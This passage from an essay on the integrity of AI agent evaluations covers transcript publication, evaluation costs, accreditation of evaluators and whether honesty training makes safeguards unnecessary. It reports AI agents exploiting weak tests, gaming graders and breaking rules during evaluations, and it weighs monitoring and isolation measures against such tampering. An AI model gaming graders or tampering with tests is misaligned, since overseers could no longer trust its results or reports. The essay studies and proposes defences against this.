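Transcripts are harder to publish because they can reveal the tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) suggests anonymising them and giving independent evaluators controlled access. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses a similar conflict in public funding, where applicants want proof that an agency used the AI model it declared but could game the process if they knew how the model worked. It proposes using attested hardware. In its AITE programme, NIST (2026) holds the test data itself and runs volunteers'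 models in a sealed-off environment.

None of this fully replaces public scrutiny. Most of the successful attacks on SplitBench exploited weak tests, and many readers would probably find more of these faults than a few invited reviewers would. Evaluators could therefore publish and replace some of their tasks each year, although this would make scores from different years harder to compare.

### Who can afford all this

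*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* says that evaluators do not routinely study their logs because doing it well is expensive and few people hold them accountable for skipping it. AISI also lists limited money, staff and time among the constraints on evaluators. METR's investigation relied on free credits from the company it was investigating. Strict requirements could therefore favour the largest companies, which can afford them, and drive out small evaluators.

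The requirements differ widely in cost. Publishing a hash, sending log entries to another organisation and listing departures from the plan cost very little. Houlamy and colleagues spent about $3,000 on AI use to convert 180 tasks to separated grading, not counting some later rework. The expensive requirements are those that need experts to solve hard tasks, staff on call at night or people to read transcripts.

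Small evaluators could share an on-call team and an independent log holder, and apply the expensive requirements only where the result affects an important decision. In a paper that AISI summarises, the French AI evaluation institute, INESIA, similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out what is relevant to the decision.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. This would weaken the financial link between each evaluator and the company it tests. But the Forum's members are the developers themselves, so someone else should choose the evaluators.

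### Accreditation as a formality

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance". The same is true of accreditation, since an assessor who only compares documents with rules would approve an evaluator that kept perfect records of a test that measures nothing useful. The forensic cases in Colorado and Britain show that this worry is more than theoretical.

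Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that AI evaluators need the shared standards, certification and liability that made financial auditing credible. The paper's account of auditing history also supports the sceptics. Enron and WorldCom both had professional auditors, and the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, one of the main auditing reforms, only after both companies collapsed.

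Accreditation is more likely to work if assessors attack the pipeline instead of reading about it, because an evaluator cannot pass such tests with paperwork alone. Assessors could plant a false tool output, stage an alarm or ask two agents to exchange a message, as the table suggests. The tests should change between visits, since evaluators will prepare for any they can predict.

The assessor also needs independence and the power to act. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, in which a company's audit team uses a second AI agent and the provider's own logs. The audit surfaces only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. The modeled audit also finds nothing in half the classes of fault, a result that does not depend on those values.

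No organization can currently suspend an AI evaluator the way WADA suspends a laboratory. Until one exists, an accreditation scheme could publish its assessors' findings, which would at least let customers and regulators avoid an evaluator that had failed.

### Would honest models make this unnecessary?

The most attractive objection to integrity requirements is that training could remove models' tendency to tamper. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would train its models to be more honest about their actions and to exploit graders less. If such training succeeded completely, evaluators could drop much of the isolation and monitoring, which would make tests cheaper and more realistic.

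Several requirements would remain useful even if the model under test were honest. A task with a missing file would still be unsolvable, a developer could still submit the wrong version of the model, and an evaluator could still hide a bad result. Registering the model, committing to the test, checking the tasks, disclosing departures and accrediting evaluators guard against human mistakes and dishonesty.

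Evaluators could relax the other requirements gradually as evidence accumulated. If reviewers found no rule-breaking in 998 blind checks, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the model broke rules less than 0.3% of the time, provided that the model had not recognised the checks and the reviewers had missed nothing. A rate of 0.3% would still mean dozens of rule-breaking agents in a test as large as OpenAI's in mid-July.
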